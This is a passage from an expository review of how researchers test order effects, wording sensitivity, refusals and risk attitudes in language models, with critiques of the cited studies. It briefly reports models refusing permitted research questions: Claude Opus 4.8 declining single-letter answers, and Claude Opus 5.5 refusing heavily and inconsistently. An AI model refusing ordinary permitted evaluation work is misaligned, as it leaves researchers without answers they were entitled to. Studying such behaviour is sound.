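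Good exam results are therefore little reassurance about the classic problems, many of which offer options that are close in value and have no right answer. In the disease problem, for example, both programs save 200 people on average. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, but when the two portfolios were identical, nine models gave one label at least 95 percent of the probability. They point out that this preference costs the investor nothing, since the portfolios are the same. But an experimenter who studies choices between nearly equal gambles could easily mistake a preference for a label for an attitude to risk.

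An average can also hide order effects that cancel out. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a decision model called JEV compare pairs of statements in both orders. The order changed the winner in about 9 percent of pairs in each of two studies, while repeating an identical request changed it in 1.4 percent of cases. In one study the changes favored the second statement overall, but in the other they went both ways and nearly canceled out. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found a similar pattern on a test of social bias. Keeping the options in one fixed order changed the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 points, but 7.8 percent of questions switched between an answer and a non-answer depending on the order.

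### Order effects in people

People are also sensitive to the order of options, so an order effect in a model might be human-like. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey research and reports that people tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, though some researchers consider the effect too small to matter in practice.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They altered survey questions in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or replacing "not allow" with "forbid". As a control, they introduced typos and scrambled letters, which do not affect people's answers. A human-like model's answers should shift with the first group of changes but not with the second.

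None of the nine models shifted in the human direction on all five changes, and every model reacted to at least some of the misspellings. The largest Llama 2 was the most human-like, but it still responded to misspellings on three of the five question types. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to the changes that influence people and more to those that don't. Without the misspelled questions, an experimenter could have mistaken a general sensitivity to wording for a human-like bias.

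These models are old, but newer ones also differ in which position they favor. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, all but one of the seven openly available models favored the first option. Sonnet 4.6 favored the last answer on the legal questions, and JEV favored the second statement in one study. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five responses to an escalating crisis 22.1 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent expected without an order effect. Some of these preferences may match people's, but each would have to be compared with human answers to the same problem. In the Linda problem, the order of the two statements made no difference to Tversky and Kahneman's students, so a model whose answer depends on the order is not behaving like them.

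A human-like order effect is not evidence of a framing effect. The model in the worked example may favor early options for the same reason as a person reading a questionnaire, but its 60-point shift is unrelated to gains and losses. An order effect is also not always irrational. Someone who is indifferent between two options can always choose the first without violating expected utility. If that person is indifferent on both Allais questions, an experimenter could still record the answers as a violation.

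### Single letters, written answers and refusals

The answer format can also create a preference. Payne's models, for example, almost always answered that they were indifferent when the format allowed it, but took the certain amount every time they had to choose.

The answer format can reverse a position preference. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer openly. It leaned toward the last option by 12.9 points when it had to choose between fixed answers and by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Researchers therefore can't use an order effect measured in one format to correct answers in another.

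Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities often read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of letting the model write. This eliminates sampling noise but assumes that the first token is the answer. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the larger Llama 3.1 model gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1 assumes that those other replies would have split between the options in the same proportions. A high probability for "A" may also mean only that the model is about to start a sentence with that word. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared this method with written answers. Where the two disagreed, the written answers were less sensitive to option order, according to the summary in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

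Written answers need a parser, a rule for turning text into a choice. A simple parser that takes the first standalone "A" or "B" will record "A difficult question, but I prefer B" as a choice of A. If the model writes this way more often in one frame than in the other, the parser will produce a framing effect by itself.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model takes the sure option in 60 of 100 runs under the gain frame and the gamble in 40. Under the loss frame, it refuses to answer in 30 of the runs in which it would have taken the sure option. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the sure option's share falls from 60 percent to 43 percent (30 of 70). This looks like a 17-point shift toward risk, although no run switched to the gamble. A safer report would give the sure option's share as 30 to 60 percent of all loss-frame runs, depending on what the model would have chosen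 in the runs it refused.

Tjuatja and colleagues repeated a question until the model gave a valid letter, which has the same effect as dropping the refusals. They also left out GPT-4 because it rarely gave a valid answer. Their results therefore describe only models and runs that complied with the format.

Whether a model follows the required answer format can depend on software the experimenter doesn't control. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas with no clear right answer and asked for a single letter. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 74 of 720 runs through Anthropic's programming interface, sometimes explaining that one letter would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation. It never refused through Anthropic's command-line program. Adding general instructions for an AI agent to the prompt also eliminated the refusals, which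 suggests that the program's hidden instructions may have prevented them.

Letting the model answer freely avoids forcing a choice, but the model may then not choose at all. Didenko and colleagues describe a spot check on questions about values in which five of GPT-4's six free-text answers favored neither side. They also cite a study of openly available models in which a model's questionnaire answers typically had almost no correlation with its written responses to situations. It is unclear which format is closer to how a model would act, so finding a bias in single-letter answers does not by itself show that the bias would affect a written recommendation.

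### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Counterbalancing is the most reliable remedy, but it can make a model that ignores the options look undecided. On one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, Opus answered "B" in all 20 runs with each option order. It therefore chose each option 50 percent of the time on average, as an undecided model would. In a framing experiment, a model that always answered "B" would choose each option half the time in both frames and seem immune to framing.

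Won and colleagues recommend also counting the questions on which a model chooses the same letter more often in both option orders. An indifferent model would do this on about a third of the questions by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did it on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance can easily explain. When the researchers switched Opus from the command-line program to direct access, its count fell to 7, and then to 4 when they also enabled reasoning. DeepSeek's count also fell to 4. Both models could therefore choose by content on most of the dilemmas, and their apparent neutrality came largely from the test conditions.

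Reversing the list is enough to control for position only when there are two options. With three, the middle option stays in the middle, so a model that favors or avoids that position will do so in both orders. Putting each of the three options in each position takes three lists, and showing every possible order takes six. If a model answers two questions in one conversation, such as both Allais questions, the order of the questions may matter too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) therefore varies both the order of the questions and the labels of the answers.

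Combining a model's answers from different option orders makes them more stable, but not necessarily better. Ok and colleagues multiplied the probabilities a model gave each option in one order and in the reverse order, then chose the option with the highest product. This removed about a third of the cases in which the order changed the answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model kept the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when models grade texts, varying the order improves agreement with people only for models that already had a strong position bias.

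Another approach is to estimate how much a model favors each letter and divide its probabilities by that estimate. Zheng and colleagues' version of this method needs only a small sample of questions. In Ok and colleagues' tests, it reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the right answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points. But answers changed with the order as often as before, because a single correction for the whole benchmark does not make a model consistent on each question. The method also requires token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

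Neutral labels can remove only the label effect, and they do not do so reliably. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols, most models became more biased and all became less accurate. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled did not help, and asking it to think step by step made only a small difference.

Free responses remove the letters, but the options still have to appear in some order in the prompt. None of these remedies stops a model from recognizing material from its training. In the legal benchmark, some right answers were recognizable without the question, and moving them to another position did not change that. A model that has memorized the Linda problem will likewise recognize it whichever option comes first.

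## Repeating and rewording the same question

An experimenter can change a prompt without changing the problem by reordering the options or rewording the question. To tell whether new wording has changed a model's answer, the experimenter first needs to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

A model can be steady when a question is repeated but not when it is reworded, or the reverse. Suppose an experimenter writes ten versions of a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. One model always takes the sure amount with five of the wordings and always gambles with the other five, so its choices are perfectly repeatable but depend entirely on the wording. A second model chooses at random with equal odds whatever the wording, so its next answer is unpredictable. Both models take the sure amount in half of all runs.

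Most models fall somewhere in between, and their variation has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

Suppose a model choosing between a sure amount and a gamble takes the sure amount in 90 percent of runs with half of the wordings and in 30 percent with the other half, or 60 percent overall. If the sure amount counts as 1 and the gamble as 0, a choice share of p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within the two groups of wordings is 0.09 and 0.21, which averages 0.15. The difference between the groups adds the other 0.09, because each group's share is 0.3 away from the overall share and 0.3² = 0.09. Wording therefore accounts for three-eighths of the variance, and an experimenter who reran a single prompt would miss that part.

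*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which examines answers about bird flu, distinguishes between consistency when a question is repeated (repeatability) and when it is reworded (reproducibility). It averages 30 answers to each wording before comparing the wordings, which removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison.

Wording also matters for questions with a right answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. The models often changed their answers, even when they had answered the original question correctly. They also often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not use it reliably.

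### A retest after several weeks

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured both kinds of stability in eight models, using conflicts between values instead of gambles. Each prompt named two values, such as security and self-direction, and described the setting and the deadline. The model invented a dilemma that fit this description and then chose, five times per description, with a new story each time, at temperature zero. All five choices agreed in 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. When Lee repeated some of the prompts after three to four weeks, the models made the same choice in 91.7 to 98.6 percent of cases.

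This noise is too small to explain the disagreement between stories. Even in the least repeatable model, two answers to the same prompt differed only 8.3 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of 4.3 percent. If the story had no effect and errors occurred at that rate, all five choices would agree at least 80 percent of the time.

Lee concludes that the models are sensitive to framing. But the models wrote the stories themselves, so the five stories may describe different problems. The threat to security might be much graver in one story than in another, which would be a sensible reason to choose differently. Lee also treats the fact that at least three of the five choices always agreed as a sign of stable preferences. But with only two options, at least three of any five choices must agree, even if they are random.

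The disagreements were most common when models chose between closely related values, such as security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The models almost always made the same choice between universalism and hedonism. Option order also matters most when a model has no strong preference, so both kinds of instability may have the same cause.

The retest figures also have a problem, because the dates Lee gives for two of the models leave no room for a three-week interval. Lee collected the results between March 16 and April 10, 2026, and lists April 9 and 10 as the access dates for those two models.

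A retest after several weeks can also pick up changes in the model or in the software that runs it. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that answers may shift over time even when the model version, settings and prompt stay the same. In that case, collecting more answers over a longer period doesn't necessarily make the estimate more reliable. An experimenter can separate drift from sampling noise by running the prompt many times on each occasion.

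### One gamble in many wordings

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has applied both tests to choices under risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. These tokens are points in a game, not pieces of text. Each model faced each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choice shares and took the sure amount at which the curve crossed 50 percent as the model's certainty equivalent.

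The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10, the two options are equally good. The curve crosses at 9.5 if the model always takes the sure amount in that case, and at 10.5 if it always gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality.

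The researchers then tested 37 structural variants of the prompt, which kept the information but changed its form. Some replaced "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a table. Others phrased the instructions like a legal document, a game show or a detective novel. Another 31 semantic variants added statements, for example that it is a Tuesday, that a financial advisor will review the answer, or that most people choose the certain amount. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or separately.

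In the paper, *sampling stability* is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeated runs of the same prompt. *Perturbation stability* is the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across versions of the prompt. The table gives both in tokens for four leading models.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
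| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Despite their names, both measures are higher for less stable models. The paper's figures show that Opus 5 is less stable than the other three models, although the text describes it as substantially more stable.

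Sampling noise explains little of the change in Opus 5's certainty equivalents. With 50 runs per amount, the standard error of each certainty equivalent is at most about 0.04 tokens, while the structural variants changed it by 0.86 tokens. The true effect of wording is probably larger, because the rows for structural and semantic variants exclude the most variable 20 percent of the results.

The wording may have had an effect even where the table shows a zero. The sure amounts rise in steps of one token, so a model that switches sharply between 9 and 10 gets a certainty equivalent of 9.5 whether the true value is 9.1 or 9.9.

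Some of the variants also change the problem. One added sentence makes the tokens convertible into computing credits, and another makes them useless. A few structural variants give the model the goal of maximizing its tokens, which gives a cautious model good reason to gamble more. The sentence about Tuesday is a cleaner test of wording sensitivity.

Opus 5 can also reach opposite conclusions about the same choice. In another part of the benchmark, it managed a teachers' pension fund and chose between a certain 5 percent a year for ten years and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent a year. In one printed answer, it reasoned that a fairly cautious investor should take the 5 percent. In another, it calculated that even a much more cautious investor should gamble. The second calculation applied the utility formula to a single year's return, although the return would last ten years. Each answer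 followed from the argument before it, but an experimenter who recorded only the final letters would see random variation.

### Why newer models give steadier answers

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the 20-token gamble, without the added sentences and rewrites, to 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of instability fell from one generation to the next, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. Within a generation, larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

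Over the same period, the models became more risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of it.

The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so the models' answers would become stable without the models having a firm attitude to risk. Results from the older models support this explanation. Those models were closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together and when they were prompted to explain their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

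However, most older models could already calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written reasoning from seven model families. Most models had worked out the expected value in at least 93 percent of the cases where they chose the lower-value option, and they rarely got it wrong. The older models more often based their choice on the story rather than the numbers. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35 percent in GPT-4o to 93 percent in GPT-5.6. The written reasoning may not be what produced the choices, but this evidence suggests that the newer models differ mainly in acting on a calculation that older models also made.

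Models can also give stable answers without calculating expected value. In scenarios where a low outcome had an explicit consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models often took the safer option even when it was worth less on average. Rewording the question barely changed their answers. On a scale from the lowest to the highest sure amount, their certainty equivalents shifted by 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in similar scenarios where a low outcome just meant fewer trips or less revenue.

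Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model's answers are stable when the scenario leads it to one rule, whatever that rule is. If a bridge must stay open, for example, the obvious rule is to avoid the outcome that closes it. If nothing indicates how bad a low outcome would be, the model has to decide afresh in each run, and a small change in the prompt can affect its decision. The conclusion rests on only three scenarios of each kind, but it fits the definition of a systematic bias, which can follow any stable rule.

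Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception to the trend toward stability. It refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

### The same model at higher stakes

A model can give stable answers on one gamble and still treat other gambles differently. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested a gamble with an even chance of paying 50 percent more or 50 percent less than its expected value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value. The table shows how far below it the certainty equivalent was.

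| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the highest stakes, Opus 5 would accept about $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality throughout. GPT-5.6 and Gemini had been almost perfectly stable with the 20 tokens, but that result did not show that they always maximize expected value.

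Growing caution at higher stakes is not necessarily a bias. A person with savings of $5 million and a utility equal to the logarithm of total wealth would be almost perfectly risk-neutral at $10 and would give up about 9 percent at $10 million, much like GPT-5.6. Sonnet's discount at $10 is harder to reconcile with expected utility, because it gave up about a dollar to avoid a gamble between $5 and $15, and amounts that small would hardly affect anyone's wealth. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, so the models may have learned the pattern from human examples. Alternatively, their safety training may make them more careful when the consequences are larger.

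### Testing anchoring 2,430 ways

Experimenters usually report only one or a few of the many reasonable wordings of a question. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter for anchoring. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts (instructions that come before the question), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, for a total of 2,430 configurations.

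For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, the kind of ratio that came to 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and human results typically lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring, depending on the configuration. They could even pick three models from different companies that all show the human pattern and present them as a robustness check.

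But the range alone does not show that anchoring in models is unreliable. With so many configurations, a few extreme results would appear by chance, and effects should vary between models and questions. Half of the configurations reuse the other half's answers and differ only in how they handle outliers. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really have the bias. Valencia-Clavijo and Malberg et al. both found anchoring in the same direction as in humans in nearly all their tests. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly dependable, but its size depends heavily on the test.

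Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For an experiment on language models, they would specify the exact model versions, prompts and settings, and how they would handle refusals. They would also disclose which prompts and models they had already tried. Preregistration became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did.

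The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning raise the main objection. They see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low costs make the problem worse, because researchers can try hundreds of prompts and publish the one that worked. Rerunning that prompt would reproduce the result without revealing the failed attempts. Critics could try other prompts, but reviewers rarely have the time.

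Vaccaro's reply is convincing about selective reporting, but researchers still can't distinguish a bias from sensitivity to wording by preregistering an experiment with one prompt. They would have to preregister a set of wordings and report the results for all of them, which Vaccaro also recommends.

### Favorite answers in new situations

Experimenters can also move a question into a different situation. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random number or a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times and noted the most common answer. They then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and counted how often the same answer came up.

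Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, chose the monarch butterfly in all 30 direct runs and in 93 percent of the situations. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of direct runs but only 13 percent of the situations, where 3 was the most common answer. Vo and colleagues call a favorite like the monarch butterfly a *deep bias* and one like 42 a *shallow bias*.

On average, the four models tested had a clear favorite, meaning an answer they gave in more than 65 percent of direct runs, on 52.8 percent of the requests. Only about a quarter of these favorites were deep (13.2 percent of all requests), and the rest were shallow (39.6 percent). Even the 13.2 percent may overstate how often favorites hold across situations. A favorite counts as deep if its share in direct runs multiplied by its share across situations exceeds 0.40, so an answer given in every direct run needs to appear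 in only 41 percent of the situations.

The figure of one quarter shows that a model can give the same answer almost every time without having a preference that extends beyond the prompt. It does not predict how many framing or anchoring effects would survive rewording, because these favorites differ from classic biases. Many butterflies are acceptable answers, and no theory of rational choice favors one over another. The situation can also change which answer is sensible. For an invitation, a colorful butterfly is more suitable than a drab one.

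Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Training a version of Olmo on more varied answers reduced deep biases from 10.8 to 6.3 percent of requests and shallow ones from 25.0 to 14.7 percent. Deep biases fell less in percentage points, but both kinds fell by about 41 or 42 percent in proportion. Results from a system prompt that encouraged variety support the claim better. The prompt removed about 15 percent of the deep biases and 23 percent of the shallow ones.

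### Risk attitudes across different tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) went further in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by comparing different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind and obstacles, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested a portfolio. In each task, they rated the danger and then made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Separating the rating from the decision helps distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that accepts it.

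To measure repeatability, the researchers ran each model 30 times under each of three fixed conditions per task. The table shows how much the danger ratings varied relative to their average, and how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar.

| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
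| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max's ratings varied a great deal, mostly in the drone task, but it nearly always made the same decision for a given rating. If the researchers had recorded only the decisions, they might have mistaken an unstable perception of danger for an unstable attitude to risk.

The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than those of the people. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training, but six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

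They also ranked the models from most cautious to most aggressive in each task and report that the order was the same in all three. This is true only if Grok 4 is left out, because it was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1.00 to 0.33. Leaving out a model after seeing the results makes any pattern look stronger, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the rankings were random, the probability that removing some one model would leave the other five in the same order in all three tasks would be less than 1 in 2,000. Those five models therefore probably do differ in how much risk they accept, but Grok 4's caution with patients and portfolios would not have predicted its behavior in the drone task.

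## Fitting a decision rule to the choices

A risk attitude that appears in only one task or one wording is of little use for predicting the next choice. Some researchers therefore look for a single rule that covers many gambles. They assume a rule for how a chooser values a gamble, adjust its parameters to fit the observed choices as closely as possible, and interpret the parameters as attitudes to risk and loss. This interpretation makes sense only if the parameters stay about the same when the wording changes and the rule predicts choices it was not fitted to.

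### Prospect theory as a formula

Most of these studies use prospect theory, which values gains and losses separately:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x dollars

v(−x) = −λx^α for a loss of x dollars

If the exponent α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which makes a chooser cautious about gains. The loss-aversion parameter λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

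w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than they should and large ones get less. The value of a gamble is the sum of w(p) times v(x) over its outcomes. If α, λ and γ are all 1, this sum is the expected value.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical human values in 1992, which *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) lists: an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Take a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50. The gain is worth 100^0.88 = 57.54 and the loss 2.25 × 50^0.88 = 70.35. The decision weights for a 50 percent chance are 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so

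V = 0.421 × 57.54 − 0.454 × 70.35 = 24.2 − 31.9 = −7.7

A chooser with these parameters refuses the coin flip, although it is worth $25 on average, and would accept it only if the possible loss were $36 or less.

The last parameter is the noise scale s from the logit model. This chooser still accepts the coin flip 18 percent of the time when s is 5, and 40 percent of the time when s is 20.

### How noise can pass for an attitude

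If every gamble in an experiment involves only losses, λ multiplies the value of every option, and therefore the difference between any two. The logit model divides this difference by s, so only the ratio λ/s affects the choices. A chooser with λ = 2 and s = 10 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and s = 5. Gambles over gains can be used to estimate s, but only if the noise is the same for gains and losses. If a language model is more erratic when a question mentions losses, the fitted λ will be too low.

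Certainty equivalents don't solve the problem. The sure loss c that is as bad as a chance p of losing x satisfies

λc^α = w(p)λx^α

and λ cancels. To estimate it, researchers need mixed gambles, which can either win or lose money.

Noise can also distort the exponent if the formula has no parameter for it. Suppose a model picks a guaranteed $40 over a guaranteed $30 in 73 percent of runs. Neither option is risky, so the errors are not evidence of its attitude to risk. But if the researcher fixes s at 1, the formula can match this share only if 40^α − 30^α = 1, which gives an exponent of 0.53 that would usually be read as considerable risk aversion.

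Pooling answers from different prompts can also produce an estimate that matches none of them. Suppose a model values a 50 percent chance of $100 at $50 in half of the wordings and at $10 in the other half. A formula fitted to all the answers will put the value around $30 and include a large noise term.

### The early fits

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro three lists of paired gambles, 300 times each. The riskier option generally became more attractive from row to row, and the model named the last row in which it would choose the safer one. The estimated exponents were 0.40 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.50 for Gemini and 0.69 for Claude, compared with 0.52 in a human sample. Loss aversion was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini and 6.32 for Claude, compared with 3.47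 in people. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models generally resemble people, though GPT-4 Turbo gave too little weight to small probabilities, while people usually give them too much.

The answer format makes this conclusion less secure. A model that names a single row can't contradict itself by switching back and forth between the options. In the second list, the two options have the same expected value in the first row, and the riskier one has the higher expected value in every later row. A chooser who follows expected value would answer row 1, the lowest answer allowed, so every other answer looks like caution. A model that named a row from 1 to 13 at random would therefore seem cautious on this list 12 times out of 13.

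Claude's average loss aversion also describes few of its runs. The individual estimates ranged from 2.97 to 9.16, with a standard deviation of 2.84, close to the largest possible for that range and average. Most of the runs must therefore have been near one end or the other, and at most about a fifth can have been between 5 and 7.5. (The same table contains at least one misprint, because it gives another of Claude's parameters a standard deviation as large as its whole range.)

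Judging by the exponent, GPT-4 Turbo went from the most cautious of the three models to the least when the prompt asked them to imagine a person of a certain age, sex and education. The exponent of 0.40 is therefore not a fixed property of the model, though the change is not necessarily inconsistent, since the prompt asks about somebody else.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) checked whether the models' choices were consistent before fitting a decision rule to them. They offered nine models 56 gambles, each with a list of seven sure amounts to accept or reject. A consistent chooser accepts every amount above some point and rejects every amount below it. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did this in more than 80 percent of their answers, so Ross and colleagues did not estimate risk attitudes for the other seven.

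Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities in gambles over gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do in gambles over losses. GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking over losses, as people are, while GPT-4 was risk-averse. The sample prompt stated the gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged the models to choose by expected value. Telling GPT-4 to be more or less risk-averse had little reliable effect, but a single worked example in the prompt changed its choices.

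Ross and colleagues also report weaker loss aversion than in people, and say they used mixed gambles. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* suggests that their data contained no mixed gambles, because their estimates of λ were much less precise than those of the other parameters. In that paper's own experiment, which included mixed gambles, GPT-4o stated its certainty equivalents directly. It was slightly cautious about gains, but its other parameters were statistically indistinguishable from 1, so it nearly followed expected value. The prompt told it to think step by step, so it may have calculated the answer, as newer OpenAI models seem to do with the 20-token gamble.

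### Testing prospect theory with numbers and words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* whether prospect theory describes language models at all. They gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times per pair at temperature 0.7, and fitted the theory's three parameters to the share of times each model chose each gamble. They considered a fit reliable if the predicted shares were within 20 percentage points of the actual ones on average and a measure called pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. Pseudo-R² is 0 if the formula predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty.

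| Model | Exponent α | Loss aversion λ | Weighting γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 points | 0.13 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 points | 0.09 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 points | 0.12 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 points | 0.07 | no |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 points | 0.23 | yes |
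| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 points | 0.21 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 points | 0.23 | yes |
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | | | |

Qwen 7B has the smallest average error, but its parameters are hard to believe. Its γ of 3.65 means that a 50 percent chance counts as 13 percent and a 30 percent chance as 2 percent. Its λ of 0.01 is the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, and GPT-5 mini's λ of 4.00 is the highest. The formula can evidently reproduce Qwen 7B's choices, but that is weak evidence that Qwen 7B weighs gains, losses and probabilities as the formula does.

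A low pseudo-R² doesn't necessarily mean that the theory is wrong. If a language model takes the safer option in 60 percent of runs on every question, a formula that predicts this share exactly still scores only 0.03. The threshold of 0.10 can therefore exclude a model just because its choices vary between runs.

In the formula Wang and colleagues use, a lower exponent means more risk aversion. All seven exponents fitted to the models are below the human value, which makes the models look more risk-averse than people, although the paper describes them as slightly less so. Some of this apparent caution may be noise, because the formula has no noise parameter. The labels are another possible cause. The safer option was always called K, and the riskier one was worth more on average in 28 of the 35 pairs, so a habit of answering "K" would look like caution.

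They also conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely. But in the Qwen family, the 7B and 32B models met the criteria and the 14B model did not. GPT-5 mini and Gemini fit fairly well, but they were allowed to reason in writing as long as they did not calculate expected values. The other models had to answer immediately, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning.

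The researchers then replaced the percentages with words. To estimate each word's meaning, they offered a model a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and, for example, being "likely" to win $100. They took the word's meaning to be the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time. "Likely" came out at 65 percent for Qwen 32B, 42 percent for Llama and 5 percent for Qwen 7B, compared with 80 percent for people. "Possible" came out at 4 percent for GPT-5 mini and 60 percent for people. GPT-5 mini may interpret the word correctly but avoid vague odds, which would produce the same choices.

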